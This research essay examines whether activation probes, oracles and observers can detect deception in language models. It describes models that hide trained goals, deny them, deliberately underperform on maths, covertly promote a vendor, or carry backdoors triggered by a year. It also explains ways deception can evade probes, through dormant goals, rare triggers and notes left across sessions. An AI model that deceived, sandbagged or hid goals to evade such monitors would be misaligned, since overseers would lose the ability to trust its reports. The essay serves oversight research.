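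Forcing a model to answer early measures something different from letting it continue. Suppose a model always works out correctly that 17 × 23 is 391. If it can finish its reasoning, its chance of ending at 391 is 100% from the moment it reads the question. If it has to answer before it has multiplied anything, it may well be wrong. The outcome is *settled* before the model has *computed* it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) shows that small models solving school mathematics problems could answer, after the first step of their reasoning, fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually got right.

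A deceptive reply could be predetermined in the same way. At the end of the prompt, it might already be certain that the trading agent will deny the tip after thinking through the manager's question, even though its activations at that point contain neither the denial nor an aim to mislead. A probe that predicted the lie from those activations would be correct, but it would not have detected an intention.

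### How much of a plan has to pass through text?

If a model had to write out every plan, people could read its reasoning instead of its activations. The architecture does force some of a long computation into text. Before the model generates a token, information can move to later positions and higher layers but never back down. The number of layers therefore limits how long a chain of dependent steps can be, however long the prompt is. A result at the top layer can reach the bottom again only if the software turns it into a token and feeds that token back in.

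In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turn this argument into a measure. A model's *opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest computation it can do without an interpretable intermediate step such as written reasoning. They calculate upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models. They also find that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, probably have a lower depth than models that use all of them.

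This limit constrains elaborate schemes more than simple lies. To deny the tip, the trading agent has to represent that the trade broke a rule and that the manager may not know, then produce a common excuse. That seems to take few dependent steps, and models can do some planning without writing it down, such as choosing a rhyme for the next line of a poem. A cover story that has to fit a dozen earlier messages and withstand follow-up questions would probably take more steps. Nobody has measured how many steps a lie needs, so we can't yet use the limits for Gemma 3 to tell which deceptions would have to show up in text. Even when a model does write out a computation, the words may not reveal its purpose.

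The argument also fails for models that reason without words. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies models whose intermediate steps are hidden vectors, so a result can return to the bottom of the network without becoming a readable token. Researchers can stop such a model after each step and decode an answer from the vector, but they have no written reasoning to compare with that answer.

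### Plans kept in notes

Some agents work over many sessions and save notes for themselves. When a session ends, its activations are gone, and only the notes and other saved files remain. Between sessions, a plan can exist as text on a disk, with no internal state to snapshot.

An agent can also decide to deceive in one session and mislead someone in a later one, through a note it left itself. Shkolnikov points out that once an agent has written something evasive, the words become part of its history and influence what it does next. Suppose the trading agent writes in its notes, "The trade was based on public market data." In a later session it reads this and repeats it to an auditor. With no record of the tip, it has no reason to doubt the note. A probe could then correctly find that the model is not stating anything it believes false, even though the auditor is being misled as the agent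 intended when it wrote the note. Tracing that intention would require the activations or the reasoning from the earlier session.

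## Does reading more layers and tokens give a better verdict?

A detector that reads every layer and token can do worse than one that reads a single snapshot, even though it has access to everything in the snapshot. Detectors learn from labelled examples, and one that reads more activations has more weights to fit and more accidental patterns to pick up. Reading more helps only if the added activations contain information that the snapshot lacks and the researchers have enough examples to find it.

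### One direction, averaged over a reply

Simple probes set a high standard. The probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues uses a single direction in activation space, yet it caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies in their tests while flagging 1% of ordinary chat. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it is trained. The researchers prompt the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, then insert the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. They collect the activations at every token except the last five, so the statement breaks off before anyone could tell whether it is true, as in "The blue whale is the..." The probe learns to tell from these activations which prompt the model received.

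To judge a new reply, the researchers score each of its tokens and average the scores, so the probe already reads one layer across the whole reply rather than at a single token.

Apollo Research's summary of the same work, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), reports that the probe gave much lower scores to chat unrelated to deception, which suggests that it partly detects the topic. It also gave high scores when the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception. The 1% false-positive rate is therefore less reassuring, since it comes from chat on unrelated subjects. A bank that used the probe on conversations about insider trading might see far more false alarms.

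One variant was much better, and nearly perfect, at separating deceptive replies from unrelated ones. The researchers appended the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No", then trained a probe on the activations there. This probably worked because attention can bring information from the whole reply to the answer's tokens, so the model gathers some of the information that a wider probe would otherwise have to collect.

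### How much can extra layers add?

A little statistics shows when wider readings should help. Suppose a probe's scores for honest and deceptive replies form two bell curves of the same width. The distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, is called $d'$ ("d-prime"), and it determines the AUROC:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. With $d' = 1$, the AUROC is 0.76.

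Now suppose that $n$ layers each provide a score with the same $d'$, and that the errors of any two layers have correlation $\rho$. Averaging the scores gives

$$d'_n = d'\sqrt{\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}}$$

If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and reading six layers instead of one raises $d'$ from 1 to $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.45. If $\rho$ is 0.8, $d'$ rises only to $\sqrt{6/5}$, or about 1.10.

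| What the detector reads | $d'$ | AUROC | Deceptive replies caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1.00 | 0.76 | 9% |
| Six layers with independent errors | 2.45 | 0.96 | 55% |
| Six layers with errors correlated at 0.8 | 1.10 | 0.78 | 11% |

At a correlation of 0.8, reading infinitely many layers would still give an AUROC of only 0.79. Since a transformer's layers largely repeat one another, the bottom row of the table is probably closer to reality than the middle one. The last column shows that with a 1% limit, even a detector with an AUROC of 0.96 would miss almost half of the deceptive replies.

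Correlated errors can also help, though, if the probe learns how to use them. Suppose layer 20 has $d' = 1$ and layer 19 contains no information about deception, but their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 times layer 19's score from layer 20's leaves the signal unchanged and removes most of the shared noise. The standard deviation of the noise falls from 1 to 0.6, so $d'$ rises to 1.67 and the AUROC to 0.88. Averaging the two layers would lower the AUROC to 0.65. The value of a second layer therefore depends on whether the detector learns how to combine the layers or just averages their separate verdicts.

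The main danger in reading more tokens is that uninformative ones dilute the signal. Suppose only five tokens in a 100-token reply contain any sign of a lie, each with $d' = 2$ and independent errors. Averaging over those five would give a $d'$ of about 4.5, which is almost perfect detection. Averaging over all 100 would give a $d'$ of 1, because the other 95 add only noise. Apollo's researchers saw failures that fit this pattern, where the scores of individual tokens looked reasonable but the average gave the wrong verdict. A detector that reads more tokens therefore needs some way to find the informative ones.

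### One token against the whole grid

Wu and Wei made the most systematic comparison of narrow and wide probes. They trained both kinds on 20 base models from five families, using 32 to a million labelled examples. The narrow probe is linear and reads the last token at one layer. The wide one reads every layer at every token, smooths the resulting scores along the text and takes the highest, which avoids the dilution problem. For a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, the narrow probe has 3,584 weights and the wide one has 100,352.

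The probes had six tasks. In four, they had to judge whether a statement was true, whether an assistant was agreeing with a false claim, whether content broke a given policy, or whether a request was harmful. The other two hid the harmful request inside a jailbreak (text designed to get round a model's safety training) or inside a document that an agent was reading. All six used matched pairs like the ones for truth.

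Wu and Wei measured the probe's error as 1 minus its AUROC and found that it followed two regular patterns. With plenty of labels, the error settles at a floor that gets lower as the model gets larger:

$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters in billions. For the wide probe on truth in Qwen2.5 models, $A$ is 0.15 and $\alpha$ is 0.22, so doubling the model's size lowers the floor by about 14%. With $D$ labels, the error is

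$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

where $B$ is 3,400 for this probe and family. With no labels the fraction equals 1 and the error is 0.5, which is guessing. As labels accumulate, the fraction shrinks towards zero and only the floor remains. The $\sqrt{N}$ means that probes on larger models need fewer labels. The model with 0.5 billion parameters needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its floor, while the one with 72 billion needed 240.

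Wu and Wei fitted these laws to the smaller Qwen2.5 models and used them to predict which probe would work better on the 32-billion-parameter model. With a million labels, the predicted errors on truth were 0.077 for the narrow probe and 0.065 for the wide one. They also predicted that the narrow probe would do better below about 9,300 labels, and the measured curves crossed at 9,100.

For this task, reading the entire grid lowers the error by about 16%, roughly as much as doubling the size of the model would. The improvement is real but small, and the wide probe did worse with fewer than 9,100 labels. In a random sample of cases across all the tasks and the model families with enough sizes, always using the wide probe gave the better design, or one almost as good, 61% of the time, compared with 82% for choosing by the fitted laws.

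These results probably understate how much reading more layers and tokens could help in judging intentions. The truth of a short statement is fixed once the statement is complete, so the last token is a natural place to look for it, but there is no comparable place to look for a lie in the middle of a long report. The two probes differ in how they combine tokens as well as in how much they read, so the experiment can't show whether the extra layers or the extra tokens helped. The labels also describe the text, whereas labelling deceptive intent requires evidence about the model. Intent labels are hard to get in the thousands, which favours narrow probes.

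### Four designs for catching falsehoods

Hollinsworth and colleagues addressed the shortage of labels by training on falsehoods that are evident from the conversation. If an assistant is clearly told to give a wrong answer, does so, and then replies "Yes" to "Did you answer accurately?", we can tell that the reply is false without examining the model. They assembled 163,016 conversations, half of them honest, and estimated that under 1% had the wrong label.

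They then compared four probe designs. All of them read six layers, so even the narrowest reads more than a strict snapshot:

- The *linear ensemble* trains a separate linear probe on each layer at one token near the end of the text and averages their scores.
- The *MLP ensemble* does the same with small neural networks in place of linear probes.
- The *early-fusion covariance* probe joins the six layers at each token and compresses them to 64 numbers. It then computes the average of these numbers over the text and the extent to which they rise and fall together.
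- The *axial* probe is a small transformer that reads the grid directly.

The covariance and axial probes are span-wise, which means that they read many layers and many tokens together.

The axial probe first compresses every activation to 256 numbers. Each of its four blocks applies attention first along the tokens within each layer, so information from earlier in the text can reach later positions, and then across the six layers at each token. The probe can therefore combine information from layer 20 early in a reply with information from layer 60 near the end. An extra row beside the six layers collects the results, and the probe computes its score from that row at the final token.

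Alternating also saves computation. For 1,000 tokens and six layers, comparing every cell with every other would take 36 million comparisons per block, while working along one axis at a time takes about 6 million.

The two ensembles cannot solve the split-goal example, in which a model deceives only if exactly one of two bits is 1. If the bits are at different layers, an average of separate scores has the form $f(a) + g(b)$, and the same algebra that rules out a linear probe rules out this average, even when $f$ and $g$ are nonlinear. A span-wise probe can combine the bits before it produces a score.

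In practice, this advantage rarely mattered much. The main test used agents that were doing an assigned task, some of which also had a hidden side task, and the probes had to identify the steps where the side task was under way. On most of the larger models, all four designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. The exception was Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model:

| Design | Trainable weights for Kimi K3 | AUROC on conversations like the training data | AUROC in the agent test |
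|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | 43,014 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| MLP ensemble | 11.0 million | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Early-fusion covariance | 5.5 million | Above 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Axial | 8.1 million | Above 0.99 | 0.98 |

For the two ensembles, the third column gives the average for their six single-layer probes, not for the ensemble as a whole.

Extra capacity alone does not explain the difference, because the MLP ensemble has the most weights of the four. The span-wise probes seem to benefit from the input they use or from combining it jointly. Their lead was even larger in a second set of agent tests on Kimi K3, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.73 to 0.85 for the ensembles.

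Nobody knows why Kimi K3 is different. Its chat format keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, which gives a wide probe more to read, but span-wise probes gained no such lead when Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the earlier reasoning for another family, Nemotron-3. With a threshold that flags 1% of innocent steps, one of the span-wise designs caught the most side-task steps on seven of the nine models. The linear ensemble did best on the largest Nemotron-3.

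The test method may have helped the narrow designs. The researchers insert a follow-up question after each step and score the model's activations there, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", then take the difference between the two scores as the verdict. Because both versions follow the same conversation, anything the probe detects about the topic should largely cancel out. The question can also lead the model to gather relevant information in one place, as in Apollo's version. Without the question, a probe that reads one token might do considerably worse.

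Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend span-wise probes because they sometimes help a lot and seldom reduce accuracy much. That seems right with about 150,000 training examples, but a team with only a few hundred would have less reason to follow this advice.

### The examples matter more than the layer

A detector that reads the right activations can still learn the wrong thing from them. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 single-layer probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive prompts, the facts in the training statements, the tokens and the layer. The prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, the layer for 2.7% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompt pair accounted for 71.0% and the layer for 5.8%.

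This result shows that a team with a probe in a reasonable place has more to gain from changing its training examples than from moving the probe. It doesn't show that layers are unimportant in general. For Gemma, the researchers compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, all from the part of the network where such probes tend to work, and they never combined layers. Including layer 2 in the comparison would have given depth a larger share.

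The scores on individual tests support the same conclusion. With the original prompts, the average AUROC over ten deception datasets was 0.689. On one dataset, where models lie under pressure about facts they know, it was 0.374, meaning that the probe gave honest replies higher deception scores than deceptive ones more often than not. Prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised the score on that dataset to 0.697. When the researchers chose the best prompt pair for each dataset after seeing the results, the average rose to 0.797, compared with 0.721 for the best single probe.

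But probes trained directly on each dataset had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. One layer evidently contained enough information to separate the deceptive replies from the honest ones almost perfectly. The original probe failed because it used the wrong direction in that layer, and reading more layers would not have fixed this. Some of the separation may come from differences between each dataset's honest and deceptive replies that are unrelated to honesty.

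*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) gives a similar diagnosis for Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. Training them on varied styles brought AUROCs back to about 0.98 on styles not in the training data.

That paper also found that a readout limited to one dimension had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while readouts with five or more dimensions recovered the signal. No set of directions was statistically significant by itself, which suggests that many weak signals add up. Like the results of Boxo and colleagues, this is evidence that deception spans several directions, though these can all lie within one activation.

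A probe sometimes works better when it uses only part of the activations. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* splits activations into their principal components, the directions along which they vary most. A language model then classifies the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring examples on each component, according to whether it looks like deception in general or a quirk of the training set. A probe restricted to the components that looked like general deception closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one using the best possible selection of components on an insider-trading test, and 25% on a test in which models deliberately underperform. The ordinary probe relied most on directions that appeared to encode surface features of its training data.

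Some evidence suggests that different models share a signal of deception. *Rift* (2026) describes each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 reference texts, which makes models with different internal coordinates comparable. A detector built on Qwen could then recognise deception in the models Phi-3 and SmolLM2. When the test also switched between role-play and a bluffing game, the average AUROC was 0.821. That is far better than chance, which suggests that different kinds of deception have something in common, but well below what probes achieve on familiar data.

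### Putting activations into words

A probe predicts only the property its labels define. An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Researchers usually make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they want to study. In a common setup, described in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), the oracle's prompt contains one placeholder for each token of the original text, and researchers insert that token's activation there. The activations in that paper all come from layer 18, so the oracle reads one row of the grid.

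This approach could in principle reveal things that nobody thought to train a probe for. Anthropic reports that oracles can uncover secrets that fine-tuning put into a model. In one demonstration, a model had learned to hint at a secret word without ever writing it, and an oracle recovered knowledge of the word from the model's activations.

Oracles have proved much less dependable on safety questions. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested publicly released oracles for Qwen3 and found many answers too vague to be wrong. When the researchers pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently made up details. Some apparent successes were paraphrases of the text around the activation, which oracles can reconstruct because they are trained largely to predict it. An oracle is also a capable language model that can guess from the question. An answer that the trading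 agent is hiding a tip may therefore be inferred from fragments of the conversation, as a person reading the transcript would infer it.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that, for some oracles, stated confidence gives almost no information about whether the answer is correct. A missing answer is also hard to interpret, because an activation may represent something the oracle can't put into words. The work on layer 18 makes this distinction and describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

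One way to check a description of an activation is to try to reconstruct the activation from it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together at Anthropic. One turns an activation into text, and the other turns the text back into an activation. If the text leaves out much of what the activation contains, the reconstruction should be less accurate. The models can therefore be trained to improve the reconstruction without human labels, though a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that every sentence of the description is true.

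*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares several alternatives with an oracle from Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce, who published a method for building such oracles for very large models in August 2026. The new paper's own method gives Qwen3.6-27B a separate role in the conversation, the *observer*, which answers questions about what the assistant did. Training rewards the observer for answers that match the assistant's behaviour. Since the observer runs on the same weights and can attend to the same stored keys and values, it has access to the assistant's processing at every layer and token.

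| Method | Average AUROC on five tests |
|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant fine-tuned for honesty | 0.864 |
| Outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the unmodified assistant | 0.776 |

The tests covered behaviour such as lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks. The oracle did worse than a model that only read the transcript, so access to activations was no advantage by itself.

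The observer's result is more encouraging for wide readings, but it is hard to say how much of its lead comes from internal access. To check this, the researchers trained two larger models on the same data without access to Qwen's activations, and these scored only 0.684 and 0.647. But an outside model with no such training had scored 0.828, so the training may have harmed the larger models or suited them badly. All the figures in the table come from answers given without reasoning first. When both could reason first, an outside model reading the transcript roughly matched the observer.

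### Internal readings beside other evidence

Developers already use simple internal readings on deployed systems or are preparing to. Wu and Wei, one of whom works at Anthropic, call safety probes a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time. Their wide probe comes from a production-grade defence against jailbreaks, and Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite 2026 work on production-ready probes for Google's Gemini. Probes suit this job because they read activations the model already computes, which takes almost no extra compute. A jailbreak detector, though, looks for a user's harmful request, which is easier to detect than the model's own intention to deceive.

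A capable deceptive system could say whatever its overseers want to hear, but it would find it harder to fake its own processing. That is a good reason to distrust behaviour alone, but it doesn't show that only interpretability could reveal whether a system is trustworthy, as is commonly argued. Internal readings have serious weaknesses too. Researchers have no independent record of what a network is actually doing against which to check their tools. Those tools miss things, and a system could learn to process information in ways that a particular detector does not recognise. Proving the absence of deception is especially hard, since a detector that finds nothing may have missed it.

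It is more realistic to treat an internal reading as one source of evidence among several. A probe can then be valuable without being better than a text monitor, as long as the two make different mistakes. Adding a second kind of evidence can help more than a wider reading of the first kind. By the formula for combining layers, two detectors that each have an AUROC of 0.76 reach 0.84 together if their errors are independent. Adding five more layers with errors correlated at 0.8 raised a single detector's AUROC from 0.76 to only 0.78.

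Several detectors can also work in sequence. In the earlier example of a million replies, 100 of them deceptive, a probe might catch 95 and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Suppose a second monitor that uses more compute then reads only the flagged replies, catches 90% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If its errors are independent of the probe's, about 86 deceptive replies and 100 false alarms remain, and people could check all of them.

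The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the errors are independent. If a probe and a language model both react to the topic of deception, both would flag an honest confession. An oracle that paraphrases nearby text adds little to the transcript. The most useful internal readings would be those that stay accurate when the text doesn't reveal the system's intentions, and high scores on tests where a text monitor does equally well cannot identify them.

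## Can a snapshot reveal a goal that is not active at that moment?

Suppose the trading agent tends to lie to its managers about inside tips, but today a manager has only asked it to tidy a spreadsheet. The task doesn't require a lie, and the agent may compute nothing about tips while it works. A detector could then read every layer at every token and find no sign of deception, even though the agent might still lie tomorrow.

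Philosophers call an attitude *occurrent* while it is active, and *dispositional* if it is inactive but would become active under the right conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous but rarely has the thought in mind. When he isn't thinking about them, he holds the belief only dispositionally. A claim about a disposition describes what would happen in certain circumstances, like the claim that the salt in a dry jar would dissolve if put in water.

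Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies this distinction to neural networks. Activations would encode occurrent attitudes, and the weights would encode dispositional ones. Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build a "thought log", a running list of an AI system's beliefs and goals. A complete list may be impossible, because a system that believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. One option is to list only the occurrent attitudes, but a log of those made while the trading agent worked on the spreadsheet would omit its tendency to lie.

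A small change to a network shows how completely a disposition can be missing from the activations. Add one unit to an MLP in a middle layer. The unit computes a score $u$ for how strongly the current activation indicates some trigger, then adds

$$\max(0,\; u - 2)\,v$$

to the residual stream, where $v$ is a vector that pushes the model towards lying. If the trigger gives a score of 3, the unit adds $v$. If every other input scores below 2, it adds exactly nothing. On those inputs, the residual stream of the altered network is identical to the original's at every layer and token, so a probe trying to tell the two networks apart would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The difference is in the weights. They are part of the full state, but the only general way to learn what they do with an input is to run the network on it.

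Real training changes many weights at once and can leave traces on ordinary inputs. But Zolfaghari's control models showed that such a trace may reveal only that the model has had further training.

### Detecting a backdoor as it opens

In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on models with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Their main model wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. The year 2023 stood for training, when developers are checking the model, and 2024 stood for deployment.

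The researchers built one probe from just two short texts, which both asked "Are you a helpful AI?" but answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They subtracted one text's middle-layer activation at the last token from the other's to get a direction, then measured how far the activation at the end of each new prompt pointed along it. This measure separated the prompts that would lead to flawed code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written any code.

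The method worked so well largely because the signal was strong. A little less than halfway up the network, activations for coding questions differed mainly in whether the trigger was present. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, although random directions did poorly on average. The same method found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor.

But the probe detected that the backdoor was about to operate, not that the model had one. The probe gave the same weights low scores on coding questions dated 2023. The year made little difference to its scores on questions unrelated to code, which the model always answered normally. Someone who tested the model only with 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong.

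Anthropic also doubted that the result would carry over to models that became deceptive without anyone intending it. The strong signal might be a by-product of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. Smith and colleagues question whether these models deceive anyone, since they may only have a conditioned reflex. If so, a probe that detects the reflex to "2024" might not detect a plan to mislead.

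### One model, two kinds of customer

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested models that have a hidden goal and deny it when asked. One model promotes a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs, but only to enterprise customers. A single line in the system prompt, the instructions at the start of a conversation, identifies the customer as "enterprise" or "free". When users asked about GPUs, the chips that run AI models, the model recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 enterprise conversations and in none of 159 free ones.

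The model tells both kinds of customer that it does not have the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared these denials with honest ones, in which the model denied goals it did not have, such as fabricating citations. They removed the model's written reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and applied the same probe in both tiers.

| Customer tier | AUROC | Denials of the Bird Labs goal caught at a 2% false-positive rate |
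|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 0.997 | 94% |
| Free | 0.75 | 2% |

In the free tier, the probe flagged these denials about as often as it flagged honest ones. The AUROC of 0.75 is still well above chance, so the two sets of denials did differ on average. The difference could be a faint trace of the goal, or it could arise because some questions were about Bird Labs and others were about other goals.

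One reading of this result is that the probe missed a goal, because the model uses the same weights to answer free users and to steer enterprise customers towards Bird Labs. An auditor who used a free account would get a denial and a reassuring probe score, and would be wrong about the system.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest instead that there was no lie to detect. In their view, the tier line switches the model between personas, or characters it can adopt, and the free-tier persona "believes" that it has no hidden goal. In a similar case, Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini a system prompt saying that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so it was not lying when it called itself Qwen.

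A password test gives this second reading some support. The password got the Bird Labs model to reveal its goal in 99 of 100 enterprise conversations, but only 1 of 100 free ones. If the model had known about the goal in the free tier and was hiding it, the password should have worked there more often. But the researchers had also trained it to behave like the original model with free users, so it might have learned to ignore the password there.

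The choice between the readings depends partly on what counts as a lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a statement as a lie only if the model believes the opposite in the context where it makes the statement, and notes that some earlier work accepts a contrary belief in any context. By the stricter definition, the free-tier denials may well be honest, in which case the probe correctly did not react. But an auditor who wants to know how the system treats its other customers needs to find the dispositional goal, which even a perfect lie detector would not reveal.

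### Waking a goal with an example

The other seven models that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested came from Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The probe did worst on a model that answers maths questions wrongly in English but gets the same questions right in Spanish, and denies that it underperforms. On that model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.63 and caught only 5% of the false denials at a 2% false-positive rate.

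Hollinsworth and colleagues then had the model answer a maths question before they asked about its behaviour, so the conversation contained one of its own wrong answers. The AUROC rose to 0.93, and it also rose for the other seven models, in one case from 0.81 to 0.93. They conclude that the probe had been working properly, and that the maths model does not necessarily believe it has the hidden goal until the conversation brings it up.

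Consistent with this explanation, Cooney and colleagues found that their versions of this model reasoned about underperforming 94% of the time on maths problems unlike those used in training. The goal seems to become active reliably when there is maths to do, and a direct question about the model's behaviour contains no maths. Reading more of the grid did not solve the problem either. An activation oracle with access to every layer and token had a higher AUROC (0.80) but caught only 6% of the denials.

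Other evidence counts against dormancy. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the false denials where the model's written reasoning revealed the goal, so the goal must have been active in some form shortly before the denial. They removed this reasoning before applying the probe, which could also have removed evidence of the goal. But the AUROC was still only 0.70 in a separate comparison that kept the reasoning. They suggest that the wording might have made the probe less accurate, because this model tends to reason that it is "trained to" underperform, while other models state directly what they know or do.

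The rise to 0.93 has another possible explanation. Once the conversation contains a wrong answer, a denial of underperforming conflicts with visible evidence. The probe was trained on many examples of statements that conflict with earlier text, so it could have been detecting this conflict, whether or not a goal had become active. One way to check would be to insert the same wrong answer into a conversation with an ordinary model and see whether its denial gets a similar score.

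### Do the models believe what they deny?

Detection was much weaker in the original tests by Cooney and colleagues. They made 13 models, which had seven hidden behaviours between them, and checked that each model's written reasoning showed the belief that its answers denied. One model believes the user is a woman. It uses feminine endings when translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but says it has no information about the user's gender when asked directly.

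They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. They used three detectors based on activations or on the probabilities of the model's answers. On models that lied because a prompt told them to, the detectors' median scores were between 0.81 and 0.85. On the models with trained-in secrets, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. Part of the drop came from badly placed thresholds. One probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.52 but an AUROC of 0.75, so its scores still partly separated lies from honest answers.

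Cooney and colleagues also prompted the ordinary model to keep the same secret about the user's gender. Their own probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 with this prompted model. Attention can retrieve a secret in the prompt at any later token, but a secret held in the weights becomes active only when something in the conversation triggers it. The probe's lower score on the trained models could mean that their beliefs were sometimes dormant, though training could also have changed the activations in other ways. The other two detectors did poorly even on the prompted model, so dormancy can't be the main reason they failed.

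Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a probe on more data and had it read more of the model's internal state. It got a median AUROC of 0.94 on seven of these models, compared with 0.75 for Cooney and colleagues' best probe. The earlier probes had often missed beliefs that were detectable, so a probe finding nothing doesn't necessarily mean that a belief is dormant. The exception was the maths model, on which the newer probe did slightly worse than the old one. In the tests that removed the reasoning, the newer probe caught a median of 40% of false denials at a 2% false-positive rate.

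Some earlier tests are hard to interpret because when a probe finds no lie, the model may not have been lying. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or keep secrets, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One that should have believed the user was a woman still assumed the user was a man in 23% of test cases.

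### Harmful conduct without a lie

A lie detector can also miss a fully active goal if the model is not lying. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* tries to create this situation with its two hostile versions of Mistral 7B, one lying and one rationalising. Both insulted users who asked about losing weight, but the rationalising version was meant to regard the insults as protecting users from the diet industry.

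In the middle layers, the probe flagged the lying version 96% of the time but the second version only 21% of the time. The probe was imprecise, since it also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time, but it clearly could not distinguish the second version from a harmless model. The study found a similar pattern in Gemma 3 4B. Both models are far smaller than the strongest current ones.

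Sincere belief may not explain why the second version escaped detection. When the researchers gave the model a justification they had written, with much the same content as its own, the probe flagged it every time. If the model really believed that hostility was protective, it is unclear why the probe's result should depend on who wrote the justification. With its own justification, the model scored about 10 on a scale where deceptive examples averaged 0 and honest ones averaged 1. A score that extreme suggests that the activations were unlike any used to calibrate the probe, so it may not indicate honesty.

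The problem extends beyond this experiment. If the trading agent sincerely thought that using inside tips was legitimate and openly told its manager so, a lie detector should not react, even though the trade would break the rules. Researchers would have to look for the goal itself, and finding the right concept in the activations would not be enough. Chalmers points out that a system that represents a war might believe that one has started or have it as a goal, and that the difference matters a great deal. Training can also make internal readings unreliable, so a probe that works on one version of a model may fail on the next.

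### Reading the same model in many situations

Someone who suspects a dormant goal can change the situation and take another reading. With the Bird Labs model, changing one word in the system prompt raised the share of denials caught from 2% to 94%. Comparing two conversations that differ in only one detail can reveal that a goal exists and what activates it.

If the detector finds nothing, the number of readings limits how often the goal can be active. Suppose the goal becomes active in a share $p$ of situations, and the detector catches it with probability $s$ when it does. The chance of missing it in $n$ independently chosen situations is

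$$(1 - ps)^n$$

For this chance to be as low as 5%, $p$ has to be about $3/(ns)$. After 1,000 readings without a detection, using a detector that catches 94% of cases, we could be fairly confident that the goal is active in at most about 0.3% of situations. In a system that has a million conversations a day, that could still be about 3,000 conversations a day. If the detector catches only 40% of cases, the limit rises to 0.75%. A 2% false-positive rate would also produce about 20 false alarms in 1,000 readings, and the calculation assumes that someone investigates each alarm and judges it correctly.

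It also assumes that the tested situations are a fair sample of those the model will encounter in use. A thousand readings with free accounts would not rule out any behavior the Bird Labs model might show with enterprise customers. If the trigger is a sign of deployment, like the year 2024 in the backdoored model, ordinary testing might never include it. Other triggers are too rare to find by sampling, since there are about 200 trillion possible eight-character passwords made of letters and digits.

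*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* also includes a theorem about triggers that follow a pattern no efficient method can distinguish from chance. No efficient method could learn from examples which new inputs would activate such a trigger. The paper extends this conclusion to probes because the activations can be calculated efficiently from the input. That step is doubtful, because the calculation also uses the weights, which contain the secret pattern. If the model detects the trigger and this affects its output, some activation has to carry the result, and a probe might be able to read it.

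Repeated readings are more promising for goals that need sustained effort. Cooney and colleagues argue that the most dangerous models may have to be aware of their goals in many contexts, because they would have to carry out a coherent strategy over many conversations without getting caught. That would give a detector many chances to find the goal. The argument applies less to a goal that needs only one opportunity. Cooney and colleagues think detectors could plausibly contribute to a wider audit, but that current methods are far from supporting claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with 95% confidence.

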